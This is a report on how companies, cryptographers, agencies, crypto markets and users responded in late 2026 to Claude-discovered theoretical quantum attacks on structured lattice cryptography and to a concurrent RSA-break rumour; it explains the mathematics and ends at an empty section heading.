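# How technology companies and consumers responded to Claude's lattice cryptography result

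## What Claude found and which protections it concerns

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards. Unreleased Claude models had found the results. One of the papers describes a quantum attack, a method that only a quantum computer could run, on the kind of problem that protects two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The method is faster than earlier ones only in theory. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported that against the versions of the mathematics in actual use it is far slower than attacks researchers already knew, and even those are far too slow to be a practical threat.

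On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had privately told them of other discoveries, which affect some cryptography now in use. Those findings are unpublished, and people soon confused them with the lattice result. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) urged readers to keep the two apart, because outside cryptographers have examined the lattice result and the public panic concerned the findings that only a small circle has seen. Technology companies and their customers had to respond to both in the same week.

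### Three jobs behind a banking app

When someone opens a banking app on a café's wifi, the phone and the bank's server have three jobs to do before the account balance appears.

One is a signature check. The server sends a certificate, a signed file it uses to prove its identity, and the phone checks the signatures. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. Without this step, whoever runs the café's wifi could pose as the bank.

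Another is key agreement. The phone and the server need a shared secret key, and they have to settle on it over a network that other people may be watching. In the older methods each side picks a private number and sends the other a value computed from it. Each then combines its own private number with the value it received, and the arithmetic works out so that both arrive at the same key. An eavesdropper who copied both values still has neither private number. (In practice the signature check and the key agreement share one brief exchange of messages.)

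The AES cipher then scrambles the data itself (the balance and the payment instructions) using the key the two sides have just agreed on.

Signatures and key agreement both belong to public-key cryptography, which lets parties who share no secret communicate securely. For decades, most public-key cryptography has used one of two families of methods. RSA works because a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant but would take far too long to recover them from the product. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses points on a curve. A computer can quickly add a point to itself a secret number of times, but it cannot quickly work out that number from the result.

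A large enough quantum computer would break both kinds of older public-key cryptography, because Shor's algorithm, a quantum method from the 1990s, efficiently solves the factoring and elliptic-curve problems they rely on. In the conference talk *Why the Internet isnt ready for PQ Certificates*, Valenta lists the effect on these methods as "complete breakage". AES is much less vulnerable. Valenta concludes that a proper analysis of Grover's algorithm, the best-known quantum shortcut against AES, shows no action is necessary, although the algorithm seems at first to require keys twice as long.

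A quantum computer threatens two of the three jobs at the bank, the signature check and the key agreement, but not the AES cipher. The encrypted data is still at risk, because an attacker who can reconstruct the key from the key agreement can decrypt the data as the bank would, without breaking AES.

### Why recorded traffic puts key agreement first

Key agreement is already at risk, even though no quantum computer of the necessary size exists yet. An eavesdropper in the café can record the whole encrypted session, including the key agreement, and store it until a machine exists that can recover the key. Security people call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives health records and financial data as examples of information that may have to stay secret for years or decades. Such information is exposed to this risk from the moment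 somebody sends it. Johnson (2026) reports in *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* that US national security officials have warned for years that foreign intelligence agencies are already hoarding encrypted data for this purpose.

Some information in a banking session stays sensitive longer than the rest. A password the customer changed in 2027 is useless to a thief in 2040, but the customer may still want to keep the income figures in a mortgage application private.

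Signatures work differently, because a forged signature is useful only while somebody is relying on it. A criminal who learns in 2040 how to forge the bank's signature cannot impersonate the bank in 2026, because he would have to sit between the phone and the bank and deceive the phone during a live connection. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, therefore advised organisations to upgrade key agreement first and to plan their signature upgrades without prioritising them yet. Organisations still have to upgrade their signatures before a quantum computer can forge them.

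Post-quantum encryption, which resists attacks from both quantum and ordinary computers, has spread much faster than post-quantum signatures. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reported that the share of the company's human traffic using post-quantum encryption passed half in the last week of October 2025. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a guide from the security firm Trail of Bits, found ML-KEM, used for encryption, in most web servers and browsers, while ML-DSA, used for signatures, was only starting to appear in software and certificate signing.

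### Structured lattices and the new standards

ML-KEM and ML-DSA are NIST's main replacements for the older methods. NIST (2024) released both on 13 August of that year, as two of its first three final post-quantum standards. ML-KEM handles key agreement. The phone sends a public key, and the server uses it to wrap a fresh secret that only the phone can unwrap. ML-DSA handles signatures.

Their security comes from lattices, which are regular grids of points, like the crossings on graph paper but in hundreds of dimensions. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review described secrets hidden in grids that are easy to navigate with the right key and very hard to navigate without it.

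The underlying problem is called learning with errors. Somebody takes a secret list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to a public table to produce a long series of sums, and changes each sum by a small random amount. School algebra could recover the secret from the exact sums, but with the altered ones, each step magnifies the errors until they swamp the answer. Finding the secret then amounts to finding the grid point nearest to a given spot, and nobody knows a fast way to do that in hundreds of dimensions.

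In an unstructured lattice, every entry in the public table is random, so the table is large. In a structured lattice, the table consists of square blocks, and one row of a block determines all its other rows by a simple shifting rule. A block 256 numbers wide can therefore be stored as 256 numbers instead of 65,536. This saves a lot of space and time, but it also gives an attacker a regularity to look for. Cryptographers call the width of a block the degree, n, and the number of blocks along a side of the table the rank, k.

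Researchers already disagreed about whether the saving justified the risk. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the quantum computing theorist Aaronson (2026) recalled asking colleagues "why dance on the ledge?" when NIST chose structured lattices. He would have accepted larger keys in return for a problem with less structure, and he never got an answer that fully satisfied him. However, the best working attacks on lattice cryptography make essentially no use of the structure, as Ryan explains, so cryptographers could treat a structured lattice as about as hard to break as an unstructured one of similar size.

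### The result and its limits

In theory, Anthropic's result counts against that assumption for quantum computers. Claude found a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure, making a structured lattice easier to break than an unstructured one of similar size when the blocks have extremely large degree.

With Claude's algorithm, the number of steps in an attack grows more slowly as the blocks get wider. If an attack takes 2^n steps, where n is the block width, widening the blocks from 256 to 512 multiplies the work by 2^256, a number with 78 digits. If it takes n^(log n) steps, with logarithms to base 2, the same widening multiplies the work by only about 130,000. This second type of growth is called quasi-polynomial, and Claude's algorithm achieves it when the rank stays fixed. Both formulas leave out large constant factors and the effect of the rank, so neither gives the actual number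 of steps in an attack. Specialists took notice because designers had counted on wider blocks adding far more security than quasi-polynomial growth provides.

Real systems, however, do not use wider blocks. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree n at 256 in every version. Other lattice schemes that NIST has picked go up to 512 or 1,024, and Ryan describes all of these as much smaller than the degrees at which the new method would become useful. Stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA add blocks, which raises k and leaves n unchanged. The speed-up does not apply to increases in k, and the computation needed for the new attack rises steeply as k grows.

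The algorithm is therefore a bad way to attack lattice cryptography at the sizes people use. The most careful public estimate comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. In a footnote to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel estimated that attacking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. This lower bound is the source of the "302-digit figure" in news reports. For comparison, trying every key of 128-bit AES takes about 2^128 steps, a number with 39 digits, and NIST meant the smallest ML-KEM to be roughly that hard to break.

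Even this comparison makes the new attack look more practical than it is, because a quantum operation takes far more resources to carry out than an ordinary one. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) said that the attack would need quantum computers that do not exist and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy.

The lattice result therefore concerns the signature check and key agreement on the phone in the café only if the bank has already moved them to ML-DSA or ML-KEM. Even then, it does not change what an attacker can do today. The result does not affect AES. It also does not affect RSA or elliptic curves, which rely on other mathematics.

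### How Anthropic, outside cryptographers and NIST judged it

Anthropic said that the results have no practical consequences for today's security, and that it still counts ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available. It also said that the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, because they are a limited signal that someone may find weaknesses later. Its confidence in unstructured lattices rose. Anthropic had found no better quantum attack on them and no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and the other three papers strengthened the theoretical basis for unstructured lattices.

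A company has reasons both to exaggerate and to play down its own discovery, so the outside view counts for more here. Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, so several members of CIRG had the papers for two weeks before the public saw them. CIRG agreed that the attack falls far short of compromising the standards. It called the attack's scale "galactic" and accepted the work on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence in their favour.

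The panel thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, but left open whether they would reduce the computation needed to break systems in use. An improvement that worked at degree 256 could matter a great deal, whereas one that helped only at enormous degrees would interest mathematicians without making the bank's connection less secure.

Aaronson had sounded more alarmed at first. A few hours before the papers appeared, knowing little more than the main one's title, he wrote that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". Even then he saw no imminent danger, because the attack needs a quantum computer, its constant factors are huge, and engineers mostly deploy these methods in hybrids, which pair them with an older method so that an attacker must break both. Once he had the paper, he added a qualification, which Tsai (2026)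 reproduced in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. He noted that the computation required also grows exponentially with the rank, so the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that scaling. This brought him close to the panel's position, although his old complaint about structured lattices now looks more justified.

CIRG recommended that organisations keep moving to ML-KEM rather than wait. Those that wait will go on using RSA and elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. CIRG also advised them to choose the highest security level that each application can support, and to build systems so that one algorithm can quickly replace another. It urged NIST and other standards bodies to approve more public-key methods based on different mathematics, even if these are less efficient. NIST has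 already picked one such backup, called HQC.

NIST did not comment until 3 December. In a short statement, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It gave no technical reasons for its confidence. It also called on organisations to speed up their move to those standards, starting with high-risk and critical systems. Dustin Moody, who leads the agency's post-quantum work, told Johnson that every round of NIST's evaluation so far had led it to drop at least one algorithm because of newly discovered flaws. His remark supports the vetting process, which has caught weak candidates for almost a decade, but it also shows that new flaws are normal in this field.

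In the rest of the statement, NIST responded to a week of news about possible weaknesses in the new methods by saying it would soon publish a more aggressive timetable for retiring the older ones. The existing timetable was only weeks old, having appeared in October in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). Under that timetable, NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic curves, or marks them for phasing out, after 2030, according to Ivezic (2026) in *NIST IR 8547 Final*.

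CIRG's argument suggests that this makes sense for the lattice result, but it is unclear how far it also addresses the undisclosed findings. Soghoian observed that NIST expressed confidence only with respect to the research Anthropic reported, apparently the published lattice work, and that NIST named no algorithms and did not mention the private disclosures. The agencies that did mention them said in a joint statement that the disclosures "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Cloudflare moved up its own deadline for a full upgrade, citing AI-accelerated research in general (Cloudflare, 2026).

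### Timeline, 29 November to 5 December 2026

| Date | Event | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November | A weekend of online speculation that an AI lab can break widely used encryption continues | Unconfirmed rumour | Otto |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes its four papers | Lattice result | Otto |
| 30 November | The Cryptography Incident Review Group publishes its assessment | Lattice result | CIRG |
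| 1 December | Cloudflare tells the public that post-quantum cryptography is still safe | Lattice result | Cloudflare |
| 1 December | Trail of Bits publishes its guide for people who run affected systems | Lattice result | Ryan |
| 2 December | US agencies announce that AI companies have reported discoveries about cryptography in use | Undisclosed findings | Matishak and Martin |
| 2 December | Eight technology companies endorse the US guidance | Undisclosed findings | Soghoian |
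| 3 December | Cloudflare moves its deadline for a full upgrade from 2029 to 2027 | AI-accelerated research in general | Cloudflare |
| 3 December | NIST declares continued confidence in its post-quantum standards | Lattice result | NIST |
| 4 December | CyberScoop reports that Chrome will stop trusting certain elliptic-curve keys of certificate issuers in March 2027 | Google gave no reason | Johnson |
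| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement and name no algorithms | Undisclosed findings | Soghoian |

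## The rumour that AI had broken RSA, and the public's reaction

The rumour that an AI lab had broken RSA had no named source and was circulating well before Anthropic published anything. According to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a draft web page that tracked the claim, it grew out of speculation in October about AI results in mathematics, and anonymous posts followed in November. Some people also claimed that AI had proved P=NP, which would mean that many problems now considered too hard for computers, including those behind encryption, have fast solutions.

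Most of the alarm concerned RSA-2048, the common version of RSA in which the public number is 2,048 bits long, or about 617 digits. If the bank's certificate used RSA, anyone who could quickly factor such numbers on an ordinary computer could have posed as the bank in the café that same day.

Well-informed people did not dismiss the rumour, partly because nobody has proved that factoring is hard. In *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, Recht (2026) explained that fifty years of failed attempts suggest P and NP are different, but that RSA depends on the much simpler problem of factoring, for whose hardness he found far less evidence. He had joked online that a break would not surprise him. Aaronson took the rumour seriously because so many earlier ones about mathematical breakthroughs at the labs had turned out to be correct.

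### From a blog post to a government agency

Aaronson was also the best-known person to spread the rumour. On 25 November he wrote on his blog that the labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells" and predicted that some of the algorithms would break cryptosystems now in use. The next day, *Nature* asked in a headline whether AI had "just cracked Internet encryption".

Two days after his first post, Aaronson (2026) tried to be more exact in *Every call*. He imagined someone from a financial newsletter calling him during Thanksgiving dinner to ask whether the labs had broken RSA. He answered that he had specific information about one coming result, a major theoretical breakthrough that would "not lead to imminent danger" for any system in use. He had also heard endless rumours of worse things but knew nothing specific about them. Still, he thought it would be "astonishing"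 luck if every current protocol survived the new AI mathematicians intact.

Readers who combined these statements got a frightening claim, with the certainty of the first and the danger of the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, concluded that much of the early talk looks like a misreading of Aaronson. Aaronson had made the misreading easy by predicting breaks of deployed systems in his post of 25 November.

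On 28 November America 2.0 rated the RSA claim "low", the lowest of four ratings. A published method or a statement from a lab would have raised the rating by one step, and the top rating required someone to break real-size keys in a way others could repeat. This test is reasonable because factoring claims are unusually easy to prove. A lab that had factored a well-known 2,048-bit number could publish the two primes, and anyone with a laptop could multiply them to check.

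That weekend Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, shared a link to a placeholder page on the website of CIRG, the panel that would assess the lattice result. The group had not yet published the statement intended for the page. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported the group's launch on 29 November and noted that no public evidence confirmed a practical break. CIRG's members came from MIT, Stanford, IBM Research and elsewhere, and served in a personal capacity. They offered advice on disclosing a break, communicating with the people it affects and planning for resilience.

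A standing group of this kind is useful, and its assessment the next day did a lot to settle the lattice question, but its launch added to the uncertainty. Anyone who followed the link found a new panel of eminent cryptographers focused on broken encryption, which had not yet posted its first statement. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT professor and panel member, remarked on the "steady stream of speculation" about AI labs breaking cryptography.

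Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, then said he too was hearing "from a few people" that a lab might have cracked RSA-2048 (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). This was hearsay, and his sources may well have been repeating the same posts as everyone else.

On the morning of Monday 30 November, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security announced that its experts were "intensively reviewing" claims that somebody had broken RSA-2048. Earlier that month, the agency had raised its assessment of the general threat to IT systems to "tense to critical". It had not endorsed the claims about RSA, but the headline on Tangermann's article described the announcement as a warning that RSA "May Have Been Cracked".

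### What a posted hash can prove

Around the same time, Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, posted a cryptographic hash on X. He seems to have posted it after Musk's remark, because X gives later posts higher ID numbers and his is higher than Musk's.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its string, or to find a second text that produces the same string. Someone can therefore post the string today and reveal the text next month, and anyone can then hash the text and check that the strings match. A match shows that the text existed by the date of the post.

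The match does not show whether the text is true. Hoskinson had hashed only the title of Anthropic's unpublished paper, so the strings would have matched even if every proof in the paper had been wrong. A hash also does not show how the poster got the text. Aaronson at first described Hoskinson as one of many cryptographers briefed on the breakthrough, but described him as a "cryptocurrency executive" in the revised version that Tsai quoted.

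A hash also hides a text only as long as nobody can guess it. Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to try almost every plausible title until one produced the right string. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it. The title began "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices" and did not mention RSA or factoring, so people could see a few hours before Anthropic published that the paper was about something else.

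### The rumour beside the paper

The four papers appeared later on 30 November, and none contained a way to factor large numbers. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Papers Find Theoretical Weakness in Some Post-Quantum Systems* (2026) that the work showed no way to break 2,048-bit RSA, Bitcoin or Ethereum. CIRG's reviewers judged the attack on lattices wildly impractical.

| Point | The rumour | The published paper |
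|---|---|---|
| Target | RSA-2048 | Structured-lattice problems, which protect ML-KEM and ML-DSA |
| Machine needed | Often unstated, though the alarm made sense only for ordinary computers | A large quantum computer, which does not exist |
| Effect today | Someone can already break keys in use | None, because known attacks are faster at the sizes people use |
| Evidence | No named source, no method, no broken key | Full papers, with an outside assessment the same day |
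| Finder | An unnamed AI lab | Anthropic, with unreleased Claude models |

Some of the coverage that corrected the rumour also confused what it was about. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* described the result accurately, but introduced it as research on "the very standards at the centre of the speculation". The speculation had centred on RSA, one of the methods those standards are meant to replace. The same article repeated a point that Ryan of Trail of Bits had made to the *Wall Street Journal*, that findings like this one are hard to verify because the machines they target do not exist yet. That difficulty does not apply to a claim to have factored an RSA number.

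The rumour was right that an AI lab was holding back a major result in cryptanalysis, and it was closer to the truth about unpublished work than many people expected. Two days after the papers came out, US agencies announced the undisclosed findings but named no algorithm. Mowshowitz wrote that the talk of labs withholding discoveries was "more than rumors", but that, to the best of his understanding, nobody had "cracked" encryption. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, separately warned about RSA that week, but nobody has published a method for breaking it or shown a broken key.

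The papers therefore settled what Anthropic had been about to release. They could not settle what else the labs had.

Aaronson said he did not understand why Anthropic had not released the main paper once the rumours began, since it posed no imminent threat. He has a point, because the title alone did more to counter the RSA rumour than days of denials and guesses. But outside cryptographers had time to study the drafts, so a careful assessment was ready on the day of publication. Without that assessment, releasing the paper in the middle of the panic might have caused a different panic, about post-quantum encryption.

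### How users reacted

Some people who manage their own keys treated the rumour as a reason to act. Christine Lemmer-Webber, a free-software developer, said on 29 November that she was hearing of a possible breakthrough in factoring. Lemmer-Webber (2026) admitted that nobody knew for sure, but urged people to audit their systems and move from RSA to elliptic curves. She listed what to check first: the keys people use for encrypted email and server logins, website certificates, and the keys volunteers use to sign free software. She argued that the change was a good idea anyway and that those who waited for an announcement would have to rush.

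Switching from RSA to elliptic curves was a sound hedge against the rumour, since a fast factoring method for ordinary computers would break RSA but would not necessarily affect elliptic curves. People who followed the advice in November would still have to upgrade again to post-quantum methods.

Other people wanted reassurance. Recht's joke about RSA was inundated with replies from what he called bots, asking Grok, the chatbot on X, to allay their fears. He blamed "irresponsible rumor-mongering by another blogger". Aaronson wrote that hundreds of people on social media had accused him of much the same thing, and that one man, who turned out to be an investor in the quantum-computing company D-Wave, had demanded that his university fire him. These episodes show strong feeling among people who were already following the story online, but they are poor evidence of what ordinary bank customers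 thought or did. Cryptocurrency prices, which are available at every minute of the day, are better evidence of behaviour.

### Bitcoin and Ethereum

Bitcoin and Ethereum protect their users' coins with elliptic-curve signatures, not with RSA or lattices. The owner of a coin signs each payment with a private key, and computers across the network check the signature. An RSA break would not have affected those signatures, and the lattice result does not affect them either. The danger to them comes from a large quantum computer.

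Bitcoin is harder to protect than a bank. A bank can replace its certificate, and a signature forged in 2040 is no use against a session from 2026. A bitcoin, however, stays under the same key until its owner moves it, so a forger in 2040 could spend coins untouched for thirty years. Bitcoin also has no central authority that can order an upgrade. Developers have to agree on a new kind of signature, the people who run the network have to adopt it, and then each holder has to move coins to a new address.

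Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, responded to Anthropic's papers before the government's warning. It said that the research "does not break Bitcoin or Ethereum" and does not affect the signatures they use (Tangermann, 2026, *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*). It added that the attack does not target hash-based signatures. These are a candidate for future upgrades, and their security depends on hash functions instead of lattices. Coinbase has an obvious interest in keeping customers calm, but the mathematics supports its claims. The company also conceded that AI could greatly shorten the years of study on which confidence in any scheme depends.

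Prices fit that reading, at least for the first few days. A copy of CoinLab's *Aaronson says AI labs likely hold cryptography breakthroughs* (2026) from 29 November has a ticker showing bitcoin at about $60,750, up 2.3%, and ether, Ethereum's currency, at about $1,670. Bitcoin had fallen to a two-year low of about $55,500 earlier in November, but it was rising at the height of the RSA rumour, which had not set off a rush to sell.

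Bitcoin crashed on 3 December, the day after the US agencies' announcement. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) put the low at $50,926, about 16% below the weekend price. Ether and other large coins also fell sharply. Grigera Naón's *Bitcoin tumbles to $51,000 after Anthropic and tech giants back NSA call* (2026) reported a fall of more than 8%, bitcoin's biggest one-day drop in two years, and a recovery to around $54,000. The percentages probably differ because the outlets measured from different starting prices. Inquisitr's 13% implies a price of roughly $58,500 a day earlier. On that figure, bitcoin had fallen only about 4% since the weekend, a period that included the publication of the lattice result.

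The link between the crash and the government's warning is well supported. James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, told CNBC that fears about cryptographic security after the call from the National Security Agency (NSA) were driving the selling "in significant part". According to Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Plunges on NSA Quantum Warning* (2026), the trade outlet CoinDesk also called the NSA's release a main catalyst, but listed movements of coins from very old wallets and renewed talk of a rise in US interest rates as others.

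Borrowed money made the 3 December drop steeper. When a trader has bought with a loan and the price falls too far, the exchange automatically sells the position, which pushes the price down further. Inquisitr reported more than $2.2 billion of these forced sales across cryptocurrencies in 24 hours. Part of the drop therefore came from forced sales rather than from traders' views on the security of elliptic-curve cryptography.

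The traders who did sell out of fear were reacting to the undisclosed findings. They knew almost nothing about them, and the agencies had not named a coin. Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, argued that bitcoin's price had become "a prediction market" on whether its developers would finish a post-quantum upgrade before quantum computers arrive. He was optimistic, citing the quality of Bitcoin's cryptographers and some recent proposals. His theory explains why a warning about cryptography in general could hurt bitcoin, but the price is an imprecise forecast because it also moves with interest rates and forced sales.

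Stone (2026), in *Why Bitcoin Fell After the NSA's Cryptography Warning*, reported on 4 December that two smaller networks, Solana and Zcash, were speeding up their quantum-resistant upgrades in response. He told holders that there was nothing for them to do that day. This was true for most of them, because a holder cannot move coins to a quantum-resistant address until the network accepts one.

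## Security companies' first advice to customers

Many people who run websites and company networks had already switched to ML-KEM or planned to when they learned, on 30 November, that an AI model had found a quantum attack on the mathematics behind it. Anthropic, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits all responded within about a day, before the US agencies had mentioned any undisclosed findings. All three thought the lattice result posed no danger to systems in use, but their advice differed, partly because they were writing for different readers.

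### Anthropic's recommendation

Anthropic advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. It also recommended hybrids and systems that let them replace one algorithm with another. Both precautions fit its view that the result is a limited signal of weaknesses to come. If someone improves the attack, a hybrid still has its older algorithm, and an organisation that can swap algorithms quickly will spend less time relying on a weakened one.

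Swapping algorithms is easy in some systems and nearly impossible in others. When a banking app opens a connection, the phone sends a list of the key-agreement methods it supports, and the server chooses one it also supports. The bank's administrators can retire a method by deleting it from the server's list. A card reader with one algorithm built into its chip has no such list, so the bank would have to replace the reader. The advice therefore matters most when an organisation is buying equipment and can still reject such a device.

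Anthropic does not sell encryption products, so it had little to gain from a customer's choice of algorithm. A better reason to trust the advice is that CIRG, the independent panel, recommended much the same thing that day.

### Cloudflare's reassurance

Cloudflare published *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* at about 1 a.m. London time on 1 December, still the evening of 30 November in the United States. Cloudflare wrote it for anyone who uses the internet and said in the summary that "your encrypted data and Internet connections are still safe".

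Cloudflare's reasoning was based partly on the size of the quantum computer an attacker would need. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, Cloudflare estimated that the new algorithms require at least billions of logical qubits. A qubit is the basic unit of a quantum computer, and a logical qubit is one made reliable by error correction, usually by spreading the information over many physical qubits. Today's machines have only thousands of qubits. Cloudflare concluded that the research was "purely theoretical".

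A far smaller quantum computer could break the older methods. In an April 2026 roadmap, Cloudflare discussed an estimate by the company Oratomic that about 10,000 qubits would be enough to break P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Oratomic deliberately left out crucial details, so outsiders cannot fully check the figure. If it is roughly right, the lattice attack needs at least 100,000 times as many qubits. The real gap is wider, because Oratomic counted physical qubits and Cloudflare counted logical ones. Going back from ML-KEM to elliptic curves would therefore be a poor response to the lattice result.

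Most Cloudflare customers did not have to do anything about their public websites. Cloudflare sits between a website and its visitors, so its servers carry out the key agreement with the visitor's browser. It has offered post-quantum encryption on customers' sites since 2022, and in April it promised post-quantum security by default on every plan at no extra cost, according to a summary of its roadmap on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. If ML-KEM had to be replaced, Cloudflare would replace it for those connections. Customers would still be responsible for their own servers and private networks.

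In April, Cloudflare had advised businesses to make post-quantum support a purchasing requirement. It also reversed its earlier advice to upgrade key agreement first, because it now considered authentication, which uses signatures to check identities, more urgent.

The change followed new estimates that a capable quantum computer could arrive much sooner than previously thought. Google had brought its own deadline forward to 2029, and the technology chief of IBM Quantum Safe could not rule out attacks on a few valuable targets as early as that year. An attacker who can forge signatures can pose as an administrator or send out a fake software update, and may then stay inside the network for a long time. Some signature keys, such as those used to sign software, also stay in use for many years, so organisations need to start replacing them early.

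Cloudflare had a commercial reason to calm its customers. One of its products uses ML-KEM to encrypt traffic between company sites, and Cloudflare had described the algorithm as resting on assumptions "not known to be vulnerable to attacks by quantum computers". That description needs a qualification after the lattice result. Cloudflare also gains when people hurry to upgrade. Landymore (2026), in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet”*, reported that Cloudflare's shares rose 15% on 3 December, the day after the US advisory and the day Cloudflare moved its deadline to 2027. Still, its main claim about the lattice result matches the findings of CIRG and of Trail of Bits, which sells security reviews and consulting.

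### Why Trail of Bits said to do nothing

Ryan published the Trail of Bits guide on the afternoon of 1 December, US time. He told cryptographers they had a new line of attack to explore, and told people who neither study nor deploy these methods that they did not need to worry for now. His practical advice was for engineers whose systems use ML-KEM, ML-DSA or FN-DSA, another lattice signature method NIST has picked.

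Ryan advised engineers already running one of these algorithms: "Right now, do nothing." He argued that keeping the same algorithms and keys does not make a quantum computer any more likely to read their data, but that hurried changes could expose it today. An administrator might make a mistake when rotating keys (replacing them with new ones) or changing the cipher suites (the sets of algorithms a server accepts). Ryan judged this danger to be greater than the danger from the lattice result.

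Suppose an administrator at the bank reads the headlines and, to protect customers, deletes ML-KEM from the server's list. The app keeps working and nobody sees a warning, because the phone and the server switch to an elliptic-curve method. But every session from then on relies on elliptic curves alone, which makes "harvest now, decrypt later" easier. Allowing only the largest version of ML-KEM could have the same effect on any phone that supports only a smaller one.

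New keys would not help either. Rotating a stolen key makes the thief's copy useless. The lattice result concerns the mathematical problem behind every key, so a new key of the same size would be no stronger or weaker than the old one. On a typical web connection there is nothing to rotate, since the browser makes a fresh ML-KEM key each time. Signature keys last much longer, but replacing one means creating a new private key, storing it safely and getting a new certificate, and a rushed administrator could leak the new key in the process.

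"Do nothing" is sound advice only while the attack stays impractical. If somebody published a version that worked at the key sizes people use, leaving a system alone could become the riskier choice. Ryan allowed for this by telling engineers to start long-term preparations for a new key size or algorithm, in case standards bodies withdraw support for the current ones. He also wanted cryptographers to reassess the strength of the standards' keys.

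Ryan answered "Not yet" to the question of whether the result breaks the standards. This sounds more ominous than his explanation that the attack is impractical but cryptographers worry someone may improve it. Cloudflare's "still safe" describes the same situation. It suits a customer who wants to know whether to worry today, while Ryan's wording is more useful to an engineer planning for the next few years.

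### Watching for guidance or continuing to migrate

Ryan gave different advice to organisations that had not yet adopted these algorithms, telling them to watch for further guidance from experts and standards bodies. He thought NIST was best equipped to work out what the result meant for the standards, and expected this to take "weeks or months", not days. He also said the three algorithms still had solid foundations.

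This hardly differs from the advice to keep migrating for organisations that had finished upgrading, but the difference could be large for the others. Although Ryan did not tell anyone to stop, a manager with a tight budget could easily read "watch for guidance" as permission to postpone.

The two kinds of advice come from different comparisons. Ryan mainly compared ML-KEM before and after the lattice result, and asked whether anything had changed enough to require action. CIRG compared ML-KEM with the older method that an organisation keeps using while it waits, and on that comparison every day of waiting adds risk.

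How much a delay matters depends on its length. A company that has used RSA for fifteen years adds little to its exposure by waiting another three weeks, unless those three weeks make it miss the annual budget and wait another year.

CIRG's advice is more convincing for key agreement, where a newcomer can add ML-KEM to its existing method. Ryan's caution is more convincing for signatures, because an organisation that builds a signature method into long-lived devices may find it hard to change later. Cloudflare's argument from April counts against that caution, since those devices may still be in use when a quantum computer can forge the older signatures.

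Organisations that followed Ryan's advice soon had an official view. On 2 December, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted organisations to continue on the timelines it already recommended. The next day NIST called on organisations to speed up, but it did not provide a technical analysis, so Ryan's estimate that one would take weeks or months may still be right.

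Dille and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption*, had already reported on 1 December that industry experts thought the findings underscored the need to speed up the transition. This argument makes more sense as a point about AI than as a response to the attack itself, which seems an odd reason to adopt the new methods faster. If models can find unexpected results in mathematics that specialists have studied for decades, organisations may have less time than they planned for. But the lattice result gives no direct evidence that RSA or elliptic curves will be broken sooner, so on this result alone the British advice to keep to existing timelines seems better.

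### Products from other companies

Ryan's guide also helped people who had never heard of Trail of Bits. It listed products that use or support ML-KEM, including the browsers Chrome and Safari, the messaging apps Signal and iMessage, and OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote servers. Ryan saw no reason to believe the new attacks concretely weaken any of these uses. His view is somewhat more credible because Trail of Bits makes none of these products.

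The companies that sell upgrades have more at stake. In a critical blog post, *Why 9 tech giants are turning a known quantum computing threat*, Walsh (2026) argued that Cloudflare and the major cloud providers profit when organisations move to services that already support post-quantum cryptography. He was writing about the nine companies he counted as endorsing the US guidance on 2 December, but the incentive already existed on 30 November. It applies to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all run large cloud businesses, and to IBM, which sells help with the transition. Walsh objected to the alarm but called the upgrade itself "absolutely necessary", especially for private messaging.

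### One company with three decisions to make

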